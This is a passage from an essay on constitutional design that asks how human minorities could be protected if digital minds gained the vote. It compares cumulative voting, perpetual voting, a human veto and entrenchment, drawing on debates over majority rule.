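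The lawyer Michael Meyer-Resende (2026), in *What Institutions Truly Subvert Democracy?*, thought this standard too strict. He warned against "vote majoritarianism", which treats majority rule as the core of democracy and makes reasonable institutions look suspect, such as upper houses in which each state has equal representation. He would judge a democracy by whether people can take part in politics, whether free elections confer real power, and whether the state respects rights and the rule of law. Levitsky and Ziblatt (2026), in *Guarding Against Minority Rule*, replied that they accept some limits on majorities but object to institutions that let partisan minorities systematically thwart or rule over electoral majorities.

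By that standard, the rules for outnumbered humans differ a great deal. The objection hardly applies to cumulative voting, because the majority still wins most of the seats. Cumulative voting can even protect majority rule. John Stuart Mill pointed out in 1861 that if narrow majorities elect every member of a parliament, a law passed by a narrow majority of members may have the support of little more than a quarter of the voters. Perpetual voting and lotteries let a minority pass some ordinary laws, but only in proportion to its numbers. A human veto over all legislation is much closer to the filibuster, and it would let a minority of one in a thousand block everyone else indefinitely. Giving humans enough extra votes to control the assembly would plainly be minority rule.

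Levitsky and Ziblatt add that majorities are less dangerous than people have feared. Norway, Denmark and New Zealand place few limits on elected majorities and are among the freest and most stable countries. But part of their explanation is that wealthy people there can protect their interests in other ways, because conservative parties often win elections and owners can move their money abroad. Humans facing a united digital majority could not expect to win an election, and there might be no human country left to move to. These countries are therefore weak evidence that humans could do without special protection.

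### Are humans guarding a privilege?

A related objection is that powerful groups about to lose control often demand limits on majorities as "political insurance", as Levitsky and Ziblatt observe. Before Chile's return to democracy, Augusto Pinochet's government gave itself nine appointed senators, enough to deny the elected majority control of the Senate. Similarly, if humans gave themselves a veto shortly before giving digital minds the vote, digital minds might reasonably suspect that the veto was meant to protect human property rather than human equality.

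The comparison is partly unfair, because humans would have vulnerable interests as well as privileges. A veto over laws on air, food and the pace of parliamentary debate would protect human needs, but one over taxes on inherited wealth is much harder to defend. Limiting special powers to a short list of subjects would reduce some of the suspicion, though the two sides would surely argue about the list. Humans could also agree to let the powers expire, as white South Africans did when they accepted a temporary guarantee of cabinet posts for minority parties after apartheid. But an expiry date suits a minority that expects to need less protection later, and humans might need more as the digital population grew.

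A digital majority could repeal any of these rules by an ordinary vote unless the constitution entrenched them (made them harder to change than other laws).

Humans could give some evidence of good faith by adopting a proportional rule while they were still the majority. In a country with a million humans and 100,000 digital minds, perpetual voting would give a united digital minority about one decision in 11, or nearly two a year. Humans would lose those votes even though they could have won them all under majority rule. A veto reserved for humans would require no such sacrifice, because a human majority could already defeat any proposal.
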